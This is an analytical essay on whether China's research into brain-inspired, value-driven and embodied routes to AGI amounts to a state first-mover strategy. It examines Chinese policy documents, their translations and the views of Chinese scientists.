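# China's Alternative Research Paths to Artificial General Intelligence and the Question of a First-Mover Strategy

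## What is claimed about China's paths to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Most AGI funding goes to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Chinese systems such as DeepSeek. Several Chinese institutes also pursue other routes: software and chips modeled on the brain, agents that act on built-in values, and robots that learn by handling objects. Western analysts disagree about how significant these routes are.

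The claim that China's alternative paths to AGI amount to a strategy comes mainly from William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) said that China was seeking a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI through a state-backed plan to model human cognition. A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain a country expects from reaching a technology before its rivals. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) explained that the gain might last because, if AI can generate better versions of itself, the leader's advantage keeps growing. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) warned that American firms had committed nearly all their resources to language models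 and would have little to fall back on if that approach failed, while China would already have made some progress on others.

Other analysts doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign that China has a Manhattan Project for AGI. They argue that the race is between American companies, which justify it by citing the supposed threat of a Chinese rival.

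In a commentary for CSET, Hannas and Chang grant that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but argue that it is pursuing AGI at the same time. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) takes this argument furthest, claiming that deployment brings the Party money and legitimacy, frontier research gives it sovereign control of the technology, and Beijing treats the two as inseparable. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. It says AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. Evidence that Beijing wants AI in every factory doesn't show which camp is right, since both expect to find it.

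### Language models, scaling, and why anyone would look elsewhere

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns enough patterns to answer questions, translate and write code. Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, a design Google engineers proposed in 2017.

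Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training text and compute (the processing power, chiefly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI). Scaling laws describe the observed pattern that a model's predictions improve at a steady rate as these inputs grow. Many American technology leaders hold a stronger belief, which Chan (2026) describes in *Does China care about AGI?*, that more compute on today's architecture will lead to AGI. This belief could be wrong even if scaling laws hold, because better prediction of text may not add up to general intelligence.

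Hannas and colleagues collect doubts about LLMs, many of them from Western researchers. The first concern data and energy. An LLM needs more text than any person could read in many lifetimes, and it cannot easily take on new knowledge after training. Anything that does not fit into its context window, the text it can process at once, requires another round of training. Training also takes a great deal of electricity, while the human brain achieves general intelligence with very little energy.

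A more philosophical complaint is that language models lack grounding. A model can process ten thousand descriptions of pouring water, but it has no experience of spilling any, and its only information about the word "spill" comes from the words that appear around it. Maximilian Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown, argues in Hannas, Chang and colleagues' *China's Embodied AI* (2025) that words without experience of the world behind them float "in some abstract space" and invite misinterpretation.

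None of this proves that LLMs will stall. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that predicting the next symbol is a plausible theory of how the brain learns, and that scaling will fix some of the defects. Hannas and colleagues report his view and note that GPT-4 improved on tests of reasoning about other minds where GPT-3.5 had fallen short. Their assessment dates from January 2025 and concerns the models of that time. Their claims about arithmetic and reasoning are now badly outdated, much more so than their claims about computing costs and power.

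Shortages of advanced chips and capital give China another reason to try cheaper paths to AGI, whether or not anybody in Beijing plans to get there first. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of the country, and Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest some $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. But these shortages explain only part of China's interest in alternatives. The laboratories that Chan describes have responded mostly by making language models more efficient, and the brain-inspired work began before the controls on AI chips were introduced in October 2022. Hannas and Chang date the approval of the China Brain Project, a 15-year research effort, to March 2016.

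### One Chinese term, two English ones

Much of the dispute about China's intent is over the meaning of the phrase 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, 通用, can mean "general" or "general-purpose". So the phrase can mean AGI, a machine as capable as a person, or AI that does many jobs instead of one, which describes any current chatbot.

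China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 contains the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which takes up less than half a sentence in some 140 pages. It can be translated as "explore development paths for AGI" or "explore development paths for general-purpose AI". Under the first translation, the Chinese state has announced that it is pursuing human-level machines rather than just more versatile software. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) adopted that reading and called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* also read the clause that way. One reader replied that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was arguably the better translation. A later reply pointed out that a five-year plan, unlike the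 2017 document, commits state resources and usually influences the promotion of provincial leaders.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of 24 members, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. This was the first time a readout of its meetings had done so, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023). An article in the Party's own newspaper, the *People's Daily*, then explained the term by contrast with "specialised" AI, which can do only set tasks. Sceptics cite this article as proof of the modest sense. However, the passage that Chan quotes from it also equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as a person does and solves new problems creatively. This gives the sceptics less support than they suppose, since such a system would be a good deal more than versatile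 software, though less than superintelligence.

CSET analysts have taken both positions on whether the Chinese phrase means AGI. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected "AGI" as too ambiguous and used "general AI" instead. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the Chinese phrase to mean broadly capable AI, which might equal human intelligence, exceed it or fall short of it. CSET's translator of Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* made a similar choice for the same reason. Later, in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, Hannas and Chang said that the Chinese and English terms are interchangeable and that both countries are "talking the same endgame". They based this on two facts: Chinese texts often print "AGI" in parentheses after the phrase, and the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that a colleague, Ben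 Goertzel, popularised in English as AGI. This is fair evidence of the phrase's origin, but it doesn't establish what a ministry means by it two decades later. If their 2022 reading was right, the phrase alone isn't enough to show that a document's goal is human-level machines.

Some Chinese figures make clear that by AGI they mean human-level intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defines it as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities". Two military authors, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, use the term in the same sense in their *PLA Daily* article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, whose original title includes the English letters "AGI". Officials, whose intentions are in dispute, seldom define the term this explicitly.

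### The alternatives and the people behind them

Brain-inspired AI copies mechanisms of the nervous system. Its typical product is the spiking neural network, whose units, like nerve cells, send a brief pulse only when their input passes a threshold. Neuromorphic chips are built to run such networks. Related programmes map the brain's wiring or connect brains to computers.

Value-driven cognitive architecture is the project of Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu wants to build an agent that sets its own tasks, guided by an internal system of values, unlike an LLM, which draws on patterns in data. The values are meant to make the agent explore and learn, and to keep it in line with what people and the Chinese state want.

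Embodied AI (具身智能) learns and acts through a body, such as a robot or an agent in a simulated world. Its advocates expect contact with real objects to supply the grounding and endless new data that text cannot. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, lists economic growth, military power and "possibly" AGI among the benefits Beijing sees in it.

Zhu is based at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city government and two national ministries helped to set up in 2020. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* says BIGAI aims to build software that "emulates or surpasses human cognition". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also state-backed, works more broadly, on large models, robots and brain emulation. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) is a centre for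 brain-inspired AI, and Zeng Yi's laboratory there is building a general AI platform on spiking networks. Peking University and Tsinghua University are BIGAI's academic partners and supply many of the leading people.

The people involved form a small circle. Zhu is also dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its vice dean, Huang Tiejun, founded BAAI. Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua, a leading figure at BAAI and the founder of Zhipu, a company that makes language models. People with such close ties could carry out a common plan, but the ties could equally be typical of a scientific elite in any capital city. Tang's career also shows that the same institutions often work on both LLMs and alternatives to them.

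### Three claims that need separate proof

Writing about these programmes tends to treat three separate claims as one: that China researches alternatives to LLMs, that the state coordinates the research in order to be first, and that the alternatives could work. Any of them can be true without the next. For example, a laboratory in Beijing might find an approach that works without a state plan, and a perfectly coordinated programme might still fail.

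Few people dispute that the research exists. Chan, who doubts that Beijing is racing at all, lists BIGAI, as well as an institute in Chongqing and a new centre in Hefei, all with general AI in their names. Charters, papers and grant lists are enough to confirm that the research exists, but they give little indication of its share of China's AI work. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) acknowledges that large models still take a significant part of China's AI investment. Only budgets, staff numbers and chip allocations would show how much is left for everything else.

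Coordination with the aim of being first is much harder to prove. The phrase "first-mover advantage" comes from a 2017 State Council plan, which applies it to AI development as a whole. Hannas and Chang extend it to a self-improving AI that nobody can catch, and they present this as their own inference. State funding does not show coordination either, because the Chinese state funds a great many things. According to a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" that the newsletter ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, the industry ministry invited projects on 通用人工智能 in the same funding round as humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Better evidence would be a programme with its own budget and deadline, a division of tasks among the institutes, and an office with the power to move people and chips between them.

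Chan proposes other signs of a state race: a rush to import Nvidia's chips, a takeover of private data centres, and an end to the open release of models. As of February 2026, Chan saw none of them. These signs are good tests for a race to scale up language models but poor ones for the alternative paths, some of which are supposed to need far less compute. A government betting on spiking networks, for example, would have no reason to hoard graphics processors. The limits of these tests don't support Hannas and Chang's argument, though, because it is very hard for an outsider to tell a strategy that leaves no trace in chips, data centres or secrecy from scattered grants.

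It is also unclear whether China's leaders care much about being first. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the technology company Tencent, has argued that once somebody shows that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and even do better, as happened with electric cars. Hannas and colleagues compare China's alternative AI research to its solar industry, which now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's panels. But solar cells were invented elsewhere, and China came to dominate the market by making them cheaply and in huge numbers. The comparison therefore fits Yao's description of a fast follower better than it fits a first-mover strategy.

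Neither Beijing's intentions nor the failings of LLMs can show whether the alternatives could work. The best argument from Hannas and colleagues is a historical precedent. Deep reinforcement learning, the basis of the program AlphaGo that beat human champions at the board game Go, combined two ideas modelled on the brain, layered processing of the senses and learning from reward. The "Skeptic" in ChinaTalk replies that the history of AI is full of research agendas that would have produced AGI if they had worked. Test results could settle the disagreement. Outsiders would need to compare the alternatives with LLMs of the same date on the same tasks, and there would need to be some sign that performance keeps rising as the systems grow. Investors backed language models more because of that kind of steady improvement than because of any theory of intelligence.

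## What state plans and Party documents say

China publishes its main technology plans, so outsiders can search them for a decision to reach AGI first. The Politburo sets the general direction, and state media publish short readouts of its meetings. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns this direction into national plans, and ministries, provinces and cities then write their own versions. Lower-level officials have to pay more attention to a phrase when a higher body uses it.

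### The first-mover phrase in the 2017 plan

The China Brain Project, approved in 2016, is older than both the national AI plan and the transformer, so it can't have started as a hedge against today's language models. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council treated brain science as a separate large project, like quantum computing, and wanted AI to support it.

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017) uses the phrase "first-mover advantage" twice. Its opening lines include the aim "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI" (构筑我国人工智能发展的先发优势, literally the first-mover advantage of "our country's AI development"). The phrase appears again in the basic principles, which call for long-term support of frontier research and more original innovation. Both passages are about AI as a whole, which in this plan includes speech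 recognition, self-driving cars, hospital diagnosis, court records and farm machinery.

In 2023 CSET made a much narrower claim, that the plan treats general AI as the way to lead the world in AI and gain a first-mover advantage, and also presents brain-inspired AI as a path toward general AI. The endnote cites the whole plan rather than a specific passage. Neither of the plan's two passages on first-mover advantage mentions general AI.

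The term 通用人工智能 appears in the plan, but far from the first-mover phrase. The Jamestown Foundation quotes it from a box of research topics, where the last item under "big data intelligence theory" is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which Jamestown translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Readers of the standard English translation could easily miss it, because the translators wrote "common AI data models". "Data" is a mistake for "mathematical", but "common" is defensible, because Chinese has no spaces between words and 通用 ("general") can describe the models instead of the intelligence. On that reading, the item would be about general-purpose mathematics for AI and would have nothing to do with human-level machines.

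The second half of CSET's claim has a similar problem. Brain-inspired computing is a separate entry six places further down the same box. The State Council wants "major breakthroughs" in it by 2030 and brain-inspired systems that can reason with common sense, but it doesn't describe either as a route to general AI. If the position of the term means anything, it ties general AI to big data, which is closer to the language-model approach than to the alternatives.

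CSET's reading has some basis. The State Council also asks for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", and for combined human-machine systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A reader could reasonably see an ambition for AGI in these lines. But the claim that China announced a plan in 2017 to be first to AGI joins two phrases that the drafters kept separate, and CSET should have presented it as an inference.

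*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), by translators of the plan, warns against reading too much into single phrases. In it, Rogier Creemers calls the plan "not a moonshot" and compares it to a list for Santa. He thinks the drafters included some terms only to placate parts of a bureaucracy that needs consensus. The last item in a box of research topics could well be one of those terms. Creemers also warns against dismissing such plans as mere paper, since officials spend political capital on drafting them and considerable resources on carrying them out.

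先发优势 ("first-mover advantage") has not become a standard phrase in national AI policy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Jamestown translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Both phrases express the idea of moving early, and both apply to AI in general. The 2026 Five-Year Plan does not use "first-mover advantage" in its guiding principles or its main passages on science and AI. The closest equivalent there is a call to seize "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which concerns using AI rather than inventing a new kind.

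### "New paths" and adoption targets, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo took up the term 通用人工智能 and called for an "innovation ecosystem" around the technology. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the "Believer" sees a shift toward serious AGI ambitions, since AGI was "just about all anyone was talking about". The "Skeptic" replies that the leaders may have been thinking mostly of language models. On either view, the Politburo was probably responding to a chatbot rather than to work in brain science or robotics.

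The city of Beijing went further a month later with measures to promote general AI. According to Hannas and colleagues, the part on "exploring new paths" lists "general agents, embodied intelligence, and brain-like intelligence". These correspond closely to Zhu's value-driven agents, robots and spiking networks. This is the clearest official backing for the alternative paths in any text of the period. However, most of the other measures serve large models. According to Jamestown's summary, the city would pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up training data, fund research on large-model algorithms and develop compilers for large models. BIGAI, BAAI and CASIA are all in Beijing, so the city government was supporting local institutes, as city governments tend to do.

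Other provinces used the term more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that drew more than 120 companies. Anhui, which had a three-year action plan for general AI, co-hosted a similar contest with over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province. Jamestown counts these events as steps in AGI's rise from a distant prospect to a policy goal. They look more like evidence for the modest translation, "general-purpose AI", because the contests were for applications and human-level AI doesn't exist yet.

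Embodied AI rose more clearly in official documents. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied systems in stages, and the top stage, G5, is AGI. Official bodies rarely place AGI at the end of an alternative path, though this grading scale has no deadline or budget. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the annual Government Work Report for the first time. Hannas and colleagues cite reporting that about ten provinces and municipalities had put embodied intelligence or robots into their own work reports. The national report also promoted large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. Its "AI+" initiative, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic jokes means "AI + literally anything but AGI", is a programme to put AI into every industry.

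On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, at which Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist from Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members. Xi Jinping called for advances in "basic theory, methods, and tools" and for software and hardware that China controls itself. Jamestown calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal. But the passages it quotes don't mention AGI, and Xi's call for self-controlled software and hardware could equally be a response to China being cut off from the best chips. Shanghai had been more explicit a few days earlier, when it listed its "AGI innovation" tasks for 2025. These covered embodied, spatial, scientific, group and brain-inspired intelligence, and the first was to build computing infrastructure for training robots.

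The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (August 2025), usually called the AI+ opinions, sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". These targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet all of them with ordinary language models.

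### The Five-Year Plan of 2026

The clause on AGI in the new Five-Year Plan ends a sentence about encouraging multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, produced for a project on Chinese legal reform, translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". This wording makes the clause look stronger than it is. The Chinese, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, has no word for "actively". 路径 can also mean one path or several, so the clause alone doesn't show that Beijing has chosen a strategy of many paths.

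Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that the verb "exploring" may show that Beijing doubts whether scaling is the only route to more general AI, or that it is reluctant to tie national strategy to a contested concept. Both are plausible, but the verb is weak evidence for either, because Chinese officials use "explore" for anything at the trial stage. The drafters also promise to explore new forms of regulation, new kinds of public service and new ways to train students.

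Commentary on the plan has mostly overlooked a second passage, which is stronger evidence that China is pursuing alternative paths. In a box on frontier science, the AI entry covers chips, basic software, model infrastructure and research on interpretability and decision-making. General intelligence appears instead in the brain science entry, whose last task is to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", and here the government names one of the alternative paths and gives it general intelligence as a goal. CSET claimed to find this link in the 2017 plan, but it appeared nine years later, in this one. The rest of the entry, however, is about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases.

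Embodied AI gets the most detailed treatment of any alternative. It has its own entry in a box of ten new industries, with plans for shared training grounds, models that act as a robot's "large brain" and "small brain", and faster commercialisation of humanoid robots. The entry presents it as a product to sell and doesn't mention AGI. The same box covers brain-computer interfaces for medical uses.

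The plan includes a general policy of trying several routes at once. The government intends to "explore diverse technology roadmaps" for all "industries of the future" and promises new ways of funding projects on which scientists disagree. It also plans to test several technical approaches to nuclear fusion. China treats any technology whose best design is uncertain this way, and it would probably do the same with AI even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI. The government is also keeping the scaling route open by planning feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, the kind one would build to train bigger models.

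### Which document named AGI first

CSET gives the date as 2017, Heide and ChinaTalk give April 2023, and Trivium gives March 2026. They differ mostly because they are counting different things.

The State Council's 2017 plan is the earliest of the three national documents to use the term 通用人工智能. CSET has the right year but overstates what the plan contains. The Politburo adopted the term in April 2023, and this was still a first for China's top leaders, because the 2017 plan came from the cabinet and the term was deep in a technical list. Trivium calls the 2026 clause "the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document", which is wrong unless the 2017 item is read as referring to general-purpose models. Jamestown contradicts itself, quoting the term from the 2017 plan and writing two pages later that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using it.

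In 2026, the government for the first time made exploring general AI a task in a five-year plan, the document that guides the rest of Chinese policy. This is partly due to timing. DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the plan notes that this is the first five-year plan since today's kind of AI became popular. The previous one dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

### Central goal or half a sentence

Jamestown's argument is worth considering despite its minor errors. Jamestown argues that Beijing runs AI policy under a "new national system" (新型举国体制), in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. If deployment and frontier research do support each other in this way, sceptics cannot rebut the argument simply by counting references to hospitals and factories.

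The documents Jamestown cites are weak evidence that AGI is the goal. It concedes that Xi didn't use the term in his 2018 speech to the Politburo, yet it treats the speech as "a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions". It describes the contents of the AI+ opinions as "AGI-adjacent". Its weakest example is a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, which it takes as a sign that AGI is now part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". The readout it quotes contrasts 通用大模型 (general large models) with models built for one industry, so 通用 here plainly means "general-purpose". If any discussion of large models counts as endorsing AGI, and not using the term counts as tacit endorsement, no document could count against the theory.

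A weak version of the sceptical reading appears in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, which infers from the shortness of the clause that the drafters probably don't understand what AGI would mean. The plan also has to cover railways, flood control and care of the elderly, so most subjects get only a brief mention. The entry on nuclear fusion is short too, and that isn't taken as evidence that Beijing doesn't understand fusion. Comparing AGI with AI in general is more useful. The draft plan's count for AI is in the title of Flanders-China's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence more than 50 times*. AI is clearly among the government's highest priorities, and AGI is one research aim within it.

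ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case on government policy, mainly because there was no moonshot project and no push to centralise resources. The Believer's best textual evidence was a *People's Daily* article of February 2025 by Gao Wen, who heads a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power rivalry. The article shows that people with access to the leadership take strong AI seriously and that the Party's newspaper will print their views, but not that the leadership has adopted them.

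That verdict dates from early 2025, before the April study session, the AI+ opinions and the Five-Year Plan. ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if the government or major investors were "radically centralizing resources" while shifting their tone in public. The tone has shifted a little since then, with general AI now in a five-year plan. But the plan doesn't give general AI its own project or put an agency in charge of it, so the official texts still favor the Skeptic's position.

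### How a sentence turns into money

The last chapter of the Five-Year Plan describes how its goals are to be carried out. The government assigns responsibility for binding targets, which are mainly in public services, the environment and security, to particular regions and departments. Targets for industrial development are only indicative, and for these the government promises favourable policies and laws. The clause on AGI has no target of either kind. Central funds go first to the "major strategic tasks" and "major engineering projects" that the plan identifies, under the rule that projects follow the plan and money follows the projects. A phrase in the plan therefore has little practical effect until a ministry turns it into a project that institutes can apply for. Brain science and embodied AI are closer than general AI to becoming such projects, because the plan's boxes already break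 them down into tasks.

The 2017 plan became much less ambitious as it was carried out. The State Council created a large national AI project, an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan, and a committee of strategic advisers. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the project had about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research efforts. The Politburo's April 2023 call was similarly scaled down. The general-AI projects in the industry ministry's funding round were data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

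Numerical targets carry over from central to local plans better than ideas do. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued its own AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its targets for 2030 include a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 per cent for AI devices and agents, the same figure as in the State Council's AI+ opinions. Officials can measure both, and their superiors can judge them by the results. Nobody knows how to measure progress along a path to AGI, so a local official who wants promotion has more reason to work on adoption.

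But the state sometimes funds research before Party documents mention it. BIGAI had state backing from 2020, three years before the Politburo used the term "general artificial intelligence", which is in the institute's name. Someone relying only on Politburo readouts would have missed this early interest.

Official texts are most reliable as evidence of what officials and scientists are allowed to pursue. Since March 2026, a laboratory director seeking a grant for general AI can cite the Five-Year Plan, and an official can cite it to defend approving the grant. The texts also show rough priorities, since a technology with its own entry in a box ranks above one that shares a sentence with others. They are also good evidence of official vocabulary, although a fashionable term can quickly lose its meaning as it spreads, as happened in Anhui and Inner Mongolia.

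State plans and Party documents are much weaker evidence of urgency. They set dated targets for other goals: 70 per cent adoption by 2027, some 10,000 robots at work under Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027, and a trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030. None gives a date for AGI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans, and it may be. A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted to reach it first would have good reason to keep the date out of its published plans. But the missing date is also what one would expect from leaders who regard AGI as a distant research topic, and nothing in the published texts shows that they believe it is close.

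## What Chinese scientists say and publish

Chinese scientists talk about AGI much more freely than officials do. The heads of several state-backed institutes have said publicly that language models will not produce AGI on their own, and one of them has called for an effort like the one that built China's atomic bomb. Some of these scientists have influence with the government. Xu Bo, the director of CASIA, chaired the government's advisory committee on AI strategy when Hannas and colleagues profiled him in 2022, and Zhu Songchun sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body. They also run laboratories that would gain from a change in research direction, so they are partly stating what they believe and partly seeking money.

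### The case against language models

Many of the statements circulating in the West come from a collection Hannas and colleagues published in January 2025. Because they chose whom to include, the collection shows that senior scientists hold these doubts, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

Zhu argues in a recent interview for Tencent's technology news site, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), that no amount of data or training gives an animal abilities that its cognitive architecture rules out. Different animals, he says, have different architectures. In his view, a language model has no stable model of the world, no mechanism for cause and effect, and no goals of its own, so more parameters and data improve what it already does without adding what it lacks. He compares scaling to giving a student a huge pile of test papers in advance, which won't give the student any general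 ability. An earlier list of defects, which Hannas and colleagues quote, includes a lack of "causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities".

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Zhu requires an AGI to handle unlimited tasks, set its own tasks, and act on internal values. A system that only follows instructions fails this test, however capable it is. The same system could pass if AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks. Zhu's claim that language models cannot become AGI is therefore partly true by definition. The claim about architecture, by contrast, is a prediction about what these models will fail to do.

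Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, says that language models compute inefficiently, don't "truly understand the physical world", and have trouble with boundaries. Hannas and colleagues take this last complaint to be about dividing text into tokens, which is harder in Chinese. Zhang wants to keep the models but combine them with the laws of physics and with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things.

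Huang Tiejun, the founder of BAAI, agrees that scaling will keep producing better models, but objects that they learn from a fixed stock of data, whereas a brain takes in information from several senses at once and in real time. He names three routes to AGI (large models, embodied models that learn by trial and reward, and emulation of the brain) and expects all three to be necessary.

Xu Bo and Pu Muming, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, make the biological case together. Artificial networks grow by adding more neurons, layers and connections of the same kind, whereas a brain has many types of neuron, connects them selectively and is organised into modules. Xu and Pu also criticise backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backward from each error to calculate how much every parameter contributed to it. It takes a lot of computing, and they think learning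 rules taken from real synapses could improve or even replace it. But they too expect language models to develop toward general AI, with the help of a body and an environment.

Zeng Yi of CASIA goes further. His team believes that "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain" and its evolution can anyone build AI that truly benefits people. The brain's example doesn't prove that other approaches would fail, so that claim needs a separate argument. Zeng made the statement in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so it reflects a general belief about AI more than a judgment of today's chatbots.

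Of these five, then, only Zhu and Zeng insist on a different foundation. Zhang, Huang and Xu want to add things to large models.

### From "two bombs" to "strategic initiative"

In July 2023 Zhu said in his home town of Ezhou that AGI was the "atomic bomb" of the information field and the "game winner" in the contest between China and the United States. He wanted China to develop AI as it had developed "two bombs and one satellite", the programme of the 1950s and 1960s that produced an atomic bomb, an intercontinental missile and a satellite. He also wanted China to form an "ace army" that would represent the national will. *Newsweek* took the remarks from a website of the *Hubei Daily*, a Party newspaper.

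This statement fits the first-mover theory better than any other by a Chinese scientist. Zhu, the director of a state-backed institute, describes AGI as a weapon that decides the contest and asks the nation to mobilise for it. But he would have no need to call for a crash programme if he already had one. Three years later, he was still complaining to 晓静 that investors only want projects they can package and sell quickly, and that original research needing five or ten years struggles to find support. His complaint is about investment firms, and BIGAI has state money, so it doesn't show that Beijing turned him down, though it is an odd complaint for the leader of a national effort to make.

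By January 2025 Zhu's language had changed. In an interview summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he calls the race for general AI a struggle to control the narrative. He argues that the United States has persuaded other countries that data, chips and compute are barriers they cannot cross, and that as a result they lose confidence and their capital goes to America. He thinks China can be the one "seizing the initiative" by reversing the design of language models, which learn one simple task from enormous amounts of data. Zhu wants "small data, big tasks", meaning agents that learn to do many things from little data. He also says China urgently needs to reform how it evaluates and rewards researchers, which suggests that the present system doesn't reward the work he has in mind.

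Zhu developed the same theme in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. He said that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington act together, and that the story of an "AGI race" draws the world's money into American data centres, power grids and chip plants. Washington tolerates the bubble, he argued, because this infrastructure will remain after it bursts, as fibre-optic cables did after the dot-com crash. He cited a US order of June 2026 as proof that no country can rely on American AI; by his account, the order made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its most advanced models. He argued that a country that works out for itself what AGI is can stay calm despite these pressures and build up "strategic initiative" (战略主动) in AGI.

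Having the initiative means setting one's own course instead of reacting to a rival. A country can do that without being first, so the phrase differs in meaning from "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), though the two are easy to confuse. Zhu is ambitious, and said that strategic initiative helps to decide whether a country can "lead the world" (引领世界) in the age of intelligent machines. But he recommends leaving the American race rather than trying to win it sooner.

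It was also his first appearance at the conference since 2019. According to 晓静, large models and the belief in scaling dominated most of the years between.

### Scientists who put large models or deployment first

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, shares some of the critics' views. He thinks that human-level AI will need a body and that the brain may hold useful clues. But where he put his laboratory's staff is better evidence of his convictions than these remarks. In 2019 the laboratory had a good international standing in knowledge graphs, which are webs of linked facts, and in graph neural networks, which learn from them. Tang stopped both lines of work and moved everyone to large models, according to his own account in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He therefore gave up the technology that Zhang Yaqin would like to bring back.

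Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a Turing Award winner, has been cited in support of both embodied AI and large models, and the two positions are compatible because he wants a robot with a large model inside it. In their December 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues quote him as saying that "embodied AGI is the next step of large language models". Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reports that Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for everything that follows, including embodied AI. Pu Muming similarly says that a language model can serve as the robot's brain. If the language model does the thinking and the robot provides the experience, whether to call the result an alternative path is partly a matter of taste.

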